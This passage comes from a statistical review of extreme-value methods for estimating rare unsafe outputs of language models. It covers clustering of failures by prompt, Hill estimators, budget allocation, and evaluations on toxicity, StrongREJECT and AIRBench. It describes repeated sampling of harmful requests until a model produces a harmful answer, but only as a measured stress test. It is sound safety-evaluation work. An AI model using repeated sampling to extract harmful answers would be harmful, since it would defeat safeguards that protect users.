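Even the distribution is hard to recover on a scale finer than $1/m$. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that, with few tosses of each coin, the maximum likelihood estimate differs from the true distribution by an average distance of order $1/m$, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ten completions per prompt, that error is of order 0.1, so the result guarantees nothing about probabilities near 0.001. Rare prompts are especially easy to miss. If one of the 1,000 prompts in the example were replaced with one that fails 2% of the time, the expected number of prompts with two or more failures would rise only from 4.6 to 5.2. That change is too small to notice, although a set of 100,000 new prompts would include about a hundred that fail this often.

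A count of zero failures still gives some information about a prompt's failure probability. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt without failures like a patient who is still alive when a study ends, because the event has not happened yet. It then gives a lower bound on the number of completions a prompt needs before its first unsafe one. Pernice and Aranguri looked at prompts with no failure in 100 completions and separated those that fail at least once in 100,000 from those that do not. By extrapolating from a less safe variant of the model, they needed up to 30 times fewer completions than plain sampling for the same accuracy.

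### Reducing a score to yes or no

A prompt's failure probability measures how often its scores exceed $u$, but not by how much. Suppose two prompts each produce a score above $u$ in 1% of their completions. The first never scores above $2u$, while half of the second's failures score above $10u$. Both enter the analysis as 0.01. Because these probabilities describe the scores at a single threshold, we cannot use them to recover the extreme value index of the risk scores, which the other three views try to estimate.

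One could repeat the analysis at several thresholds. The average of $p_i(x)$ over prompts is the probability that a score exceeds $x$, so $\gamma$ can be estimated from how fast this average falls as $x$ rises. But failures are rarer at higher thresholds. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a threshold ten times as high divides the average failure probability by 100, so measuring it with the same relative error takes about 100 times as many completions. The pooled Hill estimate doesn't need these extra completions because it uses the value of every score above $u$.

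The cut-off also affects the results. Angell and colleagues counted the top two of their judge's five values, 0.75 and 1, as harmful. A half-useful answer to a dangerous request therefore counts as safe, and a good answer counts the same as a perfect one. Feng and colleagues name the yes-or-no judge as a limitation of their model and propose a version with several levels of severity. That would recover some of the information lost to the cut-off, but the number of parameters grows with the number of levels.

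Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep the graded score and still treat prompts as the unit. They score each response by its length or repetitiveness, and estimate the probability that a random prompt produces a score above a chosen threshold. When such scores are rare, they raise the threshold in stages, each time generating new prompts similar to those that passed the previous stage. They then multiply together the shares that passed at each stage. If a tenth pass each time, the estimated probability after four stages is one in 10,000. In some cases, as few as 200 responses were enough.

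Their estimates varied greatly with the artificial distribution from which they drew the prompts, and they do not present these estimates as rates to expect in real use. They also used greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt had a single response and a single score. With no randomness within a prompt, they did not need to estimate a failure probability. Greedy decoding seldom produces rare harmful answers, so it would miss most of them.

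## First dispute: does the prompt or the draw make a score extreme

How the prompts' failure probabilities change as the threshold rises largely determines which of the four views works best.

Write $p(u)$ for the prompt exceedance probability of a randomly chosen prompt and $E$ for an average over prompts. A random completion scores above $u$ with probability $E[p(u)]$, and two completions of one prompt both do so with probability $E[p(u)^2]$. A prompt with $m$ completions has at least one exceedance with probability $1-(1-p(u))^m$. Dividing gives the two measures of clustering at the threshold $u$:

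$$\chi(u) = \frac{E[p(u)^2]}{E[p(u)]}, \qquad \theta(u) = \frac{E\big[1-(1-p(u))^m\big]}{m\,E[p(u)]}.$$

In a population like the running example, 5% of prompts exceed $u$ in 90% of completions, another 5% do so in 10%, and the rest never do. The formulas above give the same values as before, 0.82 and, with 50 completions per prompt, 0.04.

Both measures are averages over exceedances. $\chi(u)$ is the expected value of $p(u)$ for the prompt of a randomly chosen exceedance, and $\theta(u)$ is the expected value of $[1-(1-p)^m]/(mp)$, a kind of extremal index for that single prompt. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (Auld and Papastathopoulos, 2019) proved a similar result for sequences in which the strength of clustering changes over time. An unweighted average of the local indices is enough in that setting because every position has the same distribution and so the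 same expected number of exceedances.

Clustering therefore persists at high thresholds only if typical exceedances still come from prompts whose scores often exceed the threshold. In the model $X_{ij} = A_i B_{ij}$, where $A_i$ is the prompt effect and $B_{ij}$ the draw effect, this depends on whether $A_i$ or $B_{ij}$ has the heavier tail.

### A heavy-tailed prompt effect

Suppose the prompt effect follows the power law $P(A > x) = x^{-\alpha}$ for $x \ge 1$, and the draw effect has a lighter tail. With a draw effect of $b$, the score exceeds $x$ if $A$ exceeds $x/b$, which has probability $b^{\alpha}x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. Averaging over the draws gives Breiman's lemma,

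$$P(AB > x) \approx E[B^{\alpha}]\,P(A > x).$$

*Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (Ho and Dombry, 2017) states this result for any power-law tail, provided that $B$ has a finite moment of order slightly higher than $\alpha$.

Two completions of a prompt both exceed $x$ if $A$ times the smaller of their draw effects does. At least one of $m$ completions exceeds $x$ if $A$ times the largest draw effect does. Applying the lemma to each case gives the limits

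$$\chi = \frac{E[\min(B_1,B_2)^{\alpha}]}{E[B^{\alpha}]}, \qquad \theta = \frac{E[\max(B_1,\dots,B_m)^{\alpha}]}{m\,E[B^{\alpha}]}.$$

The formula for $\chi$ is a special case of one for pairs with a common random factor, proved in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth, 2018). Neither limit depends on the threshold, so raising the threshold does not break up the clusters.

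In the earlier example, $\alpha = 2$ and the draw effect is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, so $\chi = 0.75/1.083 = 0.69$ and, with 50 completions, $\theta = 0.040$. An evaluator with 200 such prompts would find about 500 scores above 4.65, from about 20 of the prompts. The standard error is 0.132 for the pooled Hill estimate and 0.111 for the estimate from prompt maxima. The maxima follow an exact power law above 1.5, so the bias that can spoil declustering does not arise.

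Prompt maxima can have a larger advantage over pooled scores when clustering is weaker. If the draw effect is exponential, $\chi$ is only 0.25, but the pooled estimate has 2.9 times the variance of the estimate from maxima. In the uniform example, it has 1.4 times the variance. Exponential draws vary more, so cluster sizes also vary more.

Clustering weakens as the tail of the draw effect approaches that of the prompt effect. Einmahl and He derive a coefficient with the same form as $\chi$ and calculate it for several distributions. If the draw effect follows a power law with index $(1+\varepsilon)\alpha$, the coefficient is $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$. With $\alpha = 2$, a draw effect with index 3 gives $\chi = 0.5$, and an index of 2.2 gives 0.17.

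According to *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026), products of a heavy-tailed common factor and a random vector can produce every possible form of limiting tail dependence, but only if the vector's components are allowed to depend on each other. The formulas above use a narrower version of this product model, in which the draws are independent.

Stock losses are a real example of a tail that comes from differences between units. In *Extreme value estimation for heterogeneous data*, Einmahl and He (2023) found a power law in losses across US stocks and traced it largely to differences in the stocks' volatility. In their later study of 1,000 large firms over 64 trading days in late 2019, their estimates of $\gamma$ across firms were usually well above 1/3, the benchmark value for an individual stock. A firm's volatility corresponds to the prompt effect, and the pooled tail is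 heavier than a typical firm's.

When the prompt effect dominates, an evaluator could also estimate the effects and analyse their tail directly. *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* (2022) constructs confidence intervals for extreme quantiles when the analyst has only a noisy estimate of each unit's true value. The intervals do not require knowing $\gamma$ and suit cases with as few as ten units beyond the quantile. However, they assume that the noise does not change the tail, which is doubtful if each estimate is based on a few highly variable completions.

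### A heavy-tailed draw effect

Now let the draw effect follow the power law and the prompt effect have the lighter tail. If no prompt effect is larger than $u$, then $p_i(u) = A_i^{\alpha}u^{-\alpha}$. Raising the threshold reduces every prompt's exceedance probability by the same factor, and

$$\chi(u) = \frac{E[A^{2\alpha}]}{(E[A^{\alpha}])^2}\,P(X > u).$$

The probability that a second completion exceeds $u$, given that the first does, is thus a fixed multiple of the probability for any completion, and both tend to zero. This agrees with Engelke and colleagues' finding that a common factor with a distinctly lighter tail typically leaves the limiting dependence of the draws unchanged. The draws here are independent, so there is no limiting dependence.

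Exceedances may still bunch on a few prompts at thresholds that an evaluator can use. Suppose we have 200 prompts, and scores exceed $u$ in 41% of completions on 20 of them and in 1% on the other 180. With 50 completions of each prompt, we expect 500 exceedances, 410 of them on the 20 prompts. At this threshold $\chi(u)$ is 0.34, and the design-effect formula would multiply the Hill estimator's variance by 17.6.

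That correction would be wrong. A completion's score exceeds $u$ if $B_{ij}$ exceeds $u/A_i$. Because a power law has the same shape above any threshold, $X_{ij}/u$ has the same distribution whichever prompt the exceedance comes from. The log ratios are therefore independent, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the usual standard error of 0.022 is correct.

The estimated probability of exceeding $u$ does need a correction, because a sample of 200 prompts might include 15 or 25 of the frequent ones instead of 20. Clustering multiplies the variance-to-mean ratio of the number of exceedances by about $1 + (m-1)\chi(u) - mq$, where $q = E[p(u)]$. This factor is 15 here, which gives the estimated probability a relative error of 17%, compared with 4% for independent scores. When we extrapolate to the level that one completion in a million exceeds, the error in the index contributes 0.24 on the log scale and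 the error in the probability of exceeding $u$ contributes 0.09. These combine to 0.26, so clustering matters little at that level.

Pooling is better than taking maxima here. The maxima would again make the tail look too heavy, and a threshold high enough to prevent this would leave only two or three exceedances in the whole pool.

Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou, in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, developed the general theory for independent observations whose tails are proportional to one another, as they are here for a given list of prompts. They estimate the common index together with the scedasis, a function that describes how the frequency of extremes varies across the sample. Einmahl (2013), in *Heteroscedastic Extremes*, shows that the Hill estimator keeps its usual variance of $\gamma^2/k$ and that its error is independent of the error in the estimated frequencies.

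These results assume that the threshold is high enough for the limit to be accurate. The next table shows how $\chi(u)$ changes with $u$ in three models. Every power law has $\alpha = 2$, and in the lognormal model the logarithm of the prompt effect has a standard deviation of 1. The column headings give the share of scores above $u$.

| Prompt effect | Draw effect | 5% | 0.1% | One in a million |
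|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Uniform, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Power law | Power law | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Lognormal | Power law | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.00005 |

The last two models look much alike at the 5% threshold, although clustering soon disappears in one and persists in the other. Engelke and colleagues found that factors with similar tails are the hardest case, in which either outcome is possible.

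The lognormal model also shows that the pooled estimate can be biased even though the draw effect has the heavier tail. At the 5% threshold, 17% of the exceedances come from prompts whose own effect is larger than $u$. The log ratios of such a prompt all include the term $\log(A_i/u)$, so they are too large on average and depend on each other. As a result, the Hill estimate centres on 0.56 instead of 0.5. An evaluator should therefore calculate the prompt-level variance from the observed log ratios even if the draws seem to dominate.

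### Tail indices that differ between prompts

So far the prompt has changed only the scale of the scores. If it also changes the tail index, the pooled estimate depends on the threshold. If each prompt's scores follow an exact power law above $u$, the pooled Hill estimate is centred on the average of the prompts' $\gamma_i$, weighted by their expected numbers of exceedances. As the threshold rises, prompts with heavier tails account for a growing share of the exceedances, so the estimate rises towards the largest $\gamma_i$.

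For example, suppose 5% of scores exceed $u$, and 90% of these exceedances come from prompts with $\gamma_i = 0.4$ and 10% from prompts with $\gamma_i = 0.8$.

| Threshold | Share of scores above it | Exceedances on heavy-tailed prompts | Centre of the Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 in 20 | 10% | 0.44 |
| $5.8u$ | 1 in 900 | 50% | 0.60 |
| $34u$ | 1 in 15,000 | 90% | 0.76 |

If we extrapolate from $u$ with the estimate of 0.44, we get $117u$ as the level that one completion in a million exceeds. The true level is about $910u$. Widening the error bar to allow for clustering does not correct this error, because the estimate is centred on the wrong value for that part of the tail.

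Whether 0.44 is too high or too low depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler (2026), in *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data*, treat two versions of the problem. In the first, a few heavier-tailed observations contaminate a sample, and the target is the index of the majority. The estimate is too high by the contaminating share of the exceedances times the difference between the indices, here $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. In the second, the heavier-tailed observations make up a fixed share of the population and the target is their index, so the same estimate is too low by $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$.

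An evaluator studying rare harmful output will usually want the second target, since users will keep sending the heavy-tailed prompts. The first is reasonable if those prompts are errors, such as a few that the judge cannot score properly. In the theory, the contamination becomes negligible only if the number of contaminating scores grows no faster than about $N^{\gamma/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is their tail index. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\xi = 0.8$, this limit is the square root of the sample size.

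Convergence is even slower when the index varies continuously across prompts. Daouia and colleagues show that the pooled estimate then approaches the largest index but falls short of it by a fraction whose leading term is $1/\log N$, which is 11% for ten thousand scores and still 7% for a million. They conclude that ignoring a variable that influences the tail is very harmful, because the analyst learns only about the variable's most dangerous value, and does so slowly.

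The alternative is to estimate the index separately for different kinds of prompts. *Conditional Extreme Value Estimation for Dependent Time Series* (Bladt, Glargaard and Henningsen, 2025) uses a Hill estimator that gives weight only to observations whose covariate is close to a chosen value. The paper applies it to the size of changes in the US crude oil price from 2007 to 2024, with a volatility index as the covariate. The tail was clearly heavier when the index was very high, and about equally heavy at middle and low values.

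For prompts, the covariate could be the topic or the length of the request. The evaluator can use the same estimator but needs a variance that treats prompts as clusters. Bladt and colleagues obtain the same variance as for independent data because extremes that are close in time rarely both have covariates in the narrow range around the value of interest. But all completions of a prompt have the same covariate, so restricting the range leaves the clusters intact.

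### A fixed list or fresh prompts

The evaluator must also decide which prompts the conclusion is about. Let $q = E[p(u)]$, so that $n$ prompts with $m$ completions each yield about $k = nmq$ exceedances. In the limit of high thresholds, the design-effect form of the Hill estimator's variance splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{k}\big[1+(m-1)\chi\big] = \frac{\gamma^2}{nq}\left[\chi + \frac{1-\chi}{m}\right].$$

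The first part, $\gamma^2\chi/(nq)$, comes from the choice of prompts and shrinks only if the evaluator adds more of them. The second comes from the randomness of the completions. If the conclusion concerns only the prompts on the list, the first part drops out and the variance is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{k}(1-\chi).$$

Einmahl and He proved this result for one draw from each of many different distributions. The result also covers repeated completions of a fixed list of prompts. In their simulations, with 5,000 samples of 1,000 values each and $k = 50$, the variance of the Hill estimate closely matched the formula.

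The standard error for fresh prompts can differ greatly from the one for the fixed list. If the limiting $\chi$ in the running example is 0.82, the two are 0.143 and 0.0095, so the naive standard error of 0.022 is too small for fresh prompts and too large for the fixed list. All three are equal when the draw effect alone determines the log ratios.

The small error for a fixed list does not justify extrapolating far beyond the data. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 2$ for the prompt effect and a uniform draw effect, the largest of 200 prompt effects is typically about 17, so no completion of those prompts can score above about 26, however often the evaluator samples them. Among fresh prompts, one completion in a million scores above about 1,040. The power law on the fixed list comes from differences between the prompts, so it cannot continue past the highest score those prompts can produce.

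Repeated completions make it easy to estimate $\chi$. Einmahl and He note that it is unclear how to do so from one observation per unit, and propose using a duplicate sample to see how many units are among the $k$ largest in both. With $m$ completions there are many duplicates, and averaging over all pairs at a common threshold gives

$$\hat\chi(u) = \frac{\sum_i N_i(N_i-1)}{(m-1)\,k},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of exceedances on prompt $i$. This is the 40/49 of the running example.

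Without duplicates, the analyst has to rely on weaker methods. Daouia and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 2.02 from the sizes of 9,001 data breaches, with a 95% interval of 1.95 to 2.09. The interval for identically distributed data would run from 1.93 to 2.12. They could not split the data into duplicate halves, so they estimated the variance from the scatter of the Hill plot, as Drees does for time series. They did not prove that this works for such data. They also chose the starting point of the calculation so that the variance would not exceed its value for identically distributed data, which partly explains why their interval is narrower.

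A better estimate for a fixed list comes from the completions themselves. Let $Y_{ij}$ be $\log(X_{ij}/u) - \hat\gamma$ if the completion exceeds $u$ and zero otherwise, and let $\bar Y_i$ be its average over the completions of prompt $i$. The variance is then

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\,\frac{m}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i\big)^2.$$

Subtracting each prompt's own average removes the differences between prompts, but the prompt-level formula for fresh prompts keeps them. This version also works when $\chi(u)$ has not reached its limit.

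### Plots that tell the cases apart

A few plots help to show where the extremes come from. The patterns in the table are for the idealised models above.

| Plot | Heavy prompt effect | Heavy draw effect | Different indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat\chi(u)$ against the threshold | Levels off above zero | Falls in proportion to the share of scores above $u$ | Usually falls |
| Mean log ratio of each prompt against its number of exceedances | Rises | Flat | Heavy-tailed prompts lie above the rest |
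| Hill estimate of each prompt above its own threshold | Similar across prompts, below the pooled estimate | Similar across prompts, near the pooled estimate | Differs between prompts |
| Pooled Hill plot | Flat | Flat | Rises as $k$ falls |

The second plot doesn't require a higher threshold, so it is the most useful one for small evaluations. Suppose again that the log ratios in the running example average 0.7 on five of the large prompts and 0.3 on the other five. If only the draws mattered, the average of 45 log ratios would have a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{45} = 0.075$, so all ten averages lie 2.7 standard errors from 0.5, which is too far to be chance. If the prompt effect accounted for nearly everything, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their actual standard deviation is 0.2, so the example lies between the two extremes.

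A few prompts can produce most of the exceedances whether the prompt factor or the draw factor has the heavier tail, so unequal counts across prompts are not enough to show which factor makes a score extreme. Einmahl describes a test of whether extremes occur equally often throughout a sample. It uses the largest gap between their cumulative frequency and a straight line. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (2022) extends the approach to serially dependent data. The result depends on the order of the observations, so the test suits prompts sorted by date or length, but not prompts in arbitrary order.

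The counts can also be misleading if some high scores are cut off below their true values. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) shows that when the analyst sees only the smaller of the true value and a random limit, the frequency of observed extremes reflects the product of two patterns, one for the values and one for the limits. If an evaluator scores answers by length and a filter stops some of them early, a prompt may have few exceedances because its answers are short or because the filter often stops them.

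The plot of $\hat\chi(u)$ is decisive only at thresholds where data are scarce. In the model with a heavy prompt effect and uniform draws, only 0.2% of prompts have any score above the level that 0.1% of scores exceed. A sample of 200 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no such prompt. An evaluation of this size can therefore show what makes scores extreme near the 5% threshold, but it can't show that the same factor still dominates at the one-in-a-million threshold.

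### Dividing a budget between prompts and completions

The same split of the variance leads to the formula given earlier for the best number of completions per prompt. If one prompt costs as much as $a$ completions, a fixed budget pays for a number of prompts proportional to $1/(a+m)$. For conclusions about fresh prompts, the variance is therefore proportional to

$$(a+m)\left(\chi+\frac{1-\chi}{m}\right) = a\chi + (1-\chi) + m\chi + \frac{a(1-\chi)}{m}.$$

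Only the last two terms depend on $m$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\chi = a(1-\chi)/m^2$, which rearranges to the earlier formula, $m = \sqrt{a(1-\chi)/\chi}$. The table gives $m$ for several values of $\chi$ and $a$.

| $\chi$ | $a = 10$ | $a = 100$ | $a = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 0.35 | 4.3 | 14 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 44 | 138 |

If $a = 10$, the running example's 200 prompts, with 50 completions each, use the same budget as 12,000 completions. With $\chi = 0.82$, using that budget for 1,000 prompts with two completions each would reduce the standard error from 0.143 to 0.067. About 1,090 prompts with one completion each would give 0.068. Two completions per prompt are better because they also make it possible to estimate $\chi$.

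The measure of dependence to use in the formula depends on the quantity being estimated. For the index, it is the correlation between the contributions $Y_{ij}$ of two completions of the same prompt, which equals $\chi$ only in the limit. If the draw effect determines the log ratios, this correlation is zero, and for estimating the index alone it would be best to sample a few prompts as often as possible. For the probability of exceeding $u$, the best number of completions per prompt is $\sqrt{a(1-\chi(u))/(\chi(u)-q)}$. In the example with one frequent prompt in ten, this is 15 when $a = 100$.

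An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a pilot by dividing the prompt-level variance by $\gamma^2/k$, subtracting 1 and dividing by $m-1$. The running example, with averages of 0.7 and 0.3, has a variance of 0.00324 and $\gamma^2/k = 0.0005$, so the estimated correlation is $(6.48-1)/49 = 0.11$. With $a = 10$, the best number of completions per prompt is about nine, which gives a standard error of 0.041, compared with 0.057 for 50 completions and 0.053 for two on the same budget. Since ten prompts supply nearly all the information in this pilot, the optimum is only a rough guide.

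## Do language model scores meet the assumptions

Correcting the Hill estimator for clusters is worthwhile only if the scores have a power-law tail. The examples so far depend on that assumption, but the second dispute is whether a tail index is meaningful for language model scores at all. Zhou tested this on real completions and found that several striking results about tail shape came from small samples, the scale of the scores or the choice of threshold.

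### A test on toxicity scores

Zhou asked whether the shape of the tail can distinguish models that have similar average scores and similar averages over the worst tenth of their scores. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each wrote one completion for every prompt in a set of 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. Detoxify, a classifier, estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. With one completion per prompt, completions cannot cluster by prompt, so the study tests the tail's shape without that complication.

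The study fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores. The distribution's shape parameter equals $\gamma$ for a heavy tail, is zero for an exponential tail and is negative for a tail with an upper limit. The Hill estimator cannot be used to distinguish these cases because it is an average of positive log ratios, so it is always positive.

Before the main run, Zhou chose five checks to apply to any pair of models. The first two use the logit of a score $s$, which is $\log(s/(1-s))$.

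| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar means | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
| Similar worst tenths | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
| Goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the fitted distribution at the 5% level |
| Stability | The estimate moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points either way |

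A difference in shape counted only if the pair passed all five checks, the two 95% intervals did not overlap, and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the third check is necessary. Adding noise to the input of a Qwen model seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit test did not reject the fit. But the 5% threshold left only 100 exceedances for each estimate. The standard error of the difference is about $(1+\gamma)\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.26, so sampling error alone could easily produce a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

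Even these values near 0.9 were misleading. For the top 5% of scores, the four models' estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails, but the fit test rejected three of the four fits. For the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01 because the scores are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and 14% of that model's top scores were above 0.9. Near that limit, the scores roughly follow a uniform distribution, which is a generalized Pareto distribution with shape −1. When Zhou converted the scores to logits, the fit test did not reject any of the four fits for the top 1%, with shapes of −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179.

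The choice of threshold still mattered. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At one of these, the top 3%, Qwen and the larger Llama model differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap. This result failed only the stability check. In the final comparison, at the top 1%, the same pair was the only one with sufficiently similar means and worst tenths. No pair passed, because this pair's difference of 0.095 was just below the required 0.10 and its intervals overlapped.

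The final comparison is weaker than the checks behind it. It uses the top 1% of 30,000 scores, which gives 300 exceedances, fewer than the required 500. The stability check cannot be applied in full, because it would need a threshold two percentage points higher, which is above the largest score. Zhou also chose the threshold after seeing the data. The difference of 0.095 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true difference could be zero or 0.2.

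The study therefore does not show that the models have the same tail shape, or that a tail index can never work for language model scores. It used one set of prompts and four fairly small models. It also tried a second score, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, but the fit test rejected every fit. The completions with the highest second scores included computer code and web page boilerplate, so the tail probably mixed different kinds of text. Zhou has not yet found real data on which a difference in shape passes all the checks.

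### Probabilities and odds

Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but the change of scale alone could produce this result. If a quantity has a power-law tail, its logarithm has an exponential tail, with shape zero. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $s/(1-s)$. So if the odds had a power-law tail, we would see a shape near zero on the logit scale.

Suppose 5% of scores exceed 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the power law continued to hold at higher scores, one completion in a million would score above about 170, which is impossible for a probability. Odds of 170 are possible, however, and correspond to a probability of 0.994. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds, so the scores can follow a power law over a wide range before the limit at 1 matters.

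The logit estimates for Qwen and the smaller Llama model are compatible with a power law in the odds, but also with normally distributed logits, which would give the odds a lighter tail than any power law. For the other two models, the 95% intervals lie entirely below zero, which is evidence against a power law on either scale.

An evaluator who prefers the odds needs a reason to think they measure harm. Three of Mistral-Nemo's highest-scoring completions were a murder threat in a story, a complaint about a football club and a quoted argument between passengers. The classifier gave all three probabilities between 0.995 and 0.998, but the argument had twice the odds of the murder threat. Odds this high measure the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a tail index computed from them describes the tail of that confidence.

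### Exceedances needed when completions cluster

To detect a true difference $\Delta$ in shape with 80% probability, in a test at the 5% level, Zhou calculates that each model needs at least

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\gamma)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

independent exceedances. For $\gamma$ near zero and $\Delta = 0.10$, this is about 1,570. Clustering multiplies the variance by $V$, so the required number grows by the same factor. The table assumes a threshold that 5% of scores exceed.

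| $V$ | Exceedances per model | Completions per model | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 31,400, with one completion each |
| 5 | 7,850 | 157,000 | 3,140, with 50 completions each |
| 40 | 62,800 | 1,256,000 | 25,120, with 50 completions each |

If $V$ is 5, repeated sampling needs five times as many completions but only a tenth as many prompts, which may be worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If $V$ is 40, close to the running example's 41, it needs 40 times as many completions and still needs four-fifths as many prompts.

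The Hill estimator gains precision by assuming a power-law tail, which is the assumption in dispute. Its variance has $\gamma^2$ in place of $(1+\gamma)^2$, so it seems to need far fewer exceedances. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it would need about 390 if the exceedances were independent, 1,960 for $V = 5$ and 15,700 for $V = 40$.

### Ties, limits and duplicate completions

Detoxify at least gives a continuous score, but many judges use only a few levels, and the resulting ties can determine the Hill estimate almost regardless of what the model wrote. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) uses the rubric of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The rubric scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as $(c+s-2)/8$, where $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and how specific the answer is. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5,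 only nine scores are possible.

With a threshold of 0.5 on this scale, the exceedances can only be 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1. Their log ratios to the threshold are 0.22, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.69, so the Hill estimate must lie between 0.22 and 0.69. If more than $k$ completions receive the top score, the threshold equals that score and the estimate is exactly zero. Assigning different numbers to the levels would also change the estimate, even if the completions stayed in the same order.

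Giving a judge more levels helps only if it can tell them apart. One of the Broadwaters graded 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. That grader and the judge agreed on 80% of the responses when the levels were failure and no failure, but on only 49% when there were three levels. Of the 77 responses that the judge placed in the middle level, the human grader placed 57 in the worst level and only three in the middle.

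A score with an upper limit cannot have a power-law tail, even without ties. The repetition score that Eshra and colleagues used, for example, lies between 0 and 1. Length looks more promising, but evaluators usually cap it. Broadwater and Broadwater allowed at most 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) per completion. An approximate power law may hold for lengths well below the cap, but extrapolating it past the cap makes no sense.

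Repeated sampling also gives no new information if the completions are copies of one another. This can happen at a low temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run at temperature zero in which a hundred draws per prompt differed only through side effects of batch processing, and recommends counting distinct responses. If all 50 completions of each prompt are identical, either all of them exceed $u$ or none do, so $\chi(u) = 1$ and $V = 50$. The naive standard error can then be too small by a factor of seven.

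Broadwater and Broadwater sampled at a temperature of 0.2 and compared 28,470 pairs of responses to the same prompts. Only 181 pairs were identical for a Qwen model and 11 for a Gemma model. But responses that differ by a few words may still receive the same score, so an evaluator should count distinct scores as well as distinct texts.

Raising the temperature avoids duplicates but changes what the evaluation measures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates that rose steadily with temperature, from about 5.5% at temperature zero. An estimate made at one temperature therefore does not apply at another.

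### Failures on a few prompts

Scores that are too coarse for a tail index can still show how strongly failures cluster. Broadwater and Broadwater drew 150 completions for each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and labelled each completion safe or unsafe. The table's third and fourth rows follow from their counts.

| | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe completions | 0.63% | 7.54% |
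| Prompts with at least one | 290 | 1,554 |
| Prompts expected if failures fell at random | about 3,490 | 5,694 |
| Unsafe completions per failing prompt | 18.6 | 41 |

$V$ is at least the mean cluster size, so it is at least 18.6 for Gemma and 41 for Qwen. After we subtract the pairs expected by chance, the variance of the unsafe rate is still at least 17 times as large for Gemma, and 30 times as large for Qwen, as it would be if completions were independent. For Gemma, this raises the standard error from 0.009 percentage points to at least 0.036.

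These figures depend on the number of completions per prompt. In a separate run with five completions per prompt, Gemma's unsafe rate was again 0.63%, but the failures came from 84 prompts, about two from each. The extremal index for this event is therefore about 0.47 with five completions and 0.05 with 150, although the model and the prompts are the same.

The prompts may also be clustered. AIRBench sorts them into 314 groups of about 18. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which prompts would fail and tested it only on groups left out of its training. Among the prompts without a failure in five completions, the 10% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 25% of Qwen's later failures and 19% of Gemma's. This suggests that similar prompts tend to have similar risks, so an evaluator should also compute the standard error with whole groups as clusters.

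Repeated sampling does produce a power law in a different quantity, the share of prompts without a success after $t$ attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues examined results on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, counting a correct answer to a problem or a harmful answer to a request as a success. They usually found that this share falls like $t^{-a}$, the law described earlier.

We can restate this in terms of waiting time. A prompt with success probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed for the first time, and under this law $1/p$ has a power-law tail with index $a$. Unlike a toxicity score, $1/p$ has no upper limit. But its largest values come from the prompts that hardly ever succeed, so for harmful requests $a$ describes the safest prompts rather than the worst completions.

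The power law also has exceptions. Every harmful request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the sampling budget, so none had a tiny probability of success, and the share of requests without a success fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to results that show power laws.

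### Clustered errors for mean scores

Evaluators of language models already correct for clusters when they report means. The practice goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who brought clustered standard errors over from the social sciences. Apart from a negligible difference in the divisor, the squared standard error of the mean $\bar s$ of $N$ scores is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\Bigg[\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Bigg]^2,$$

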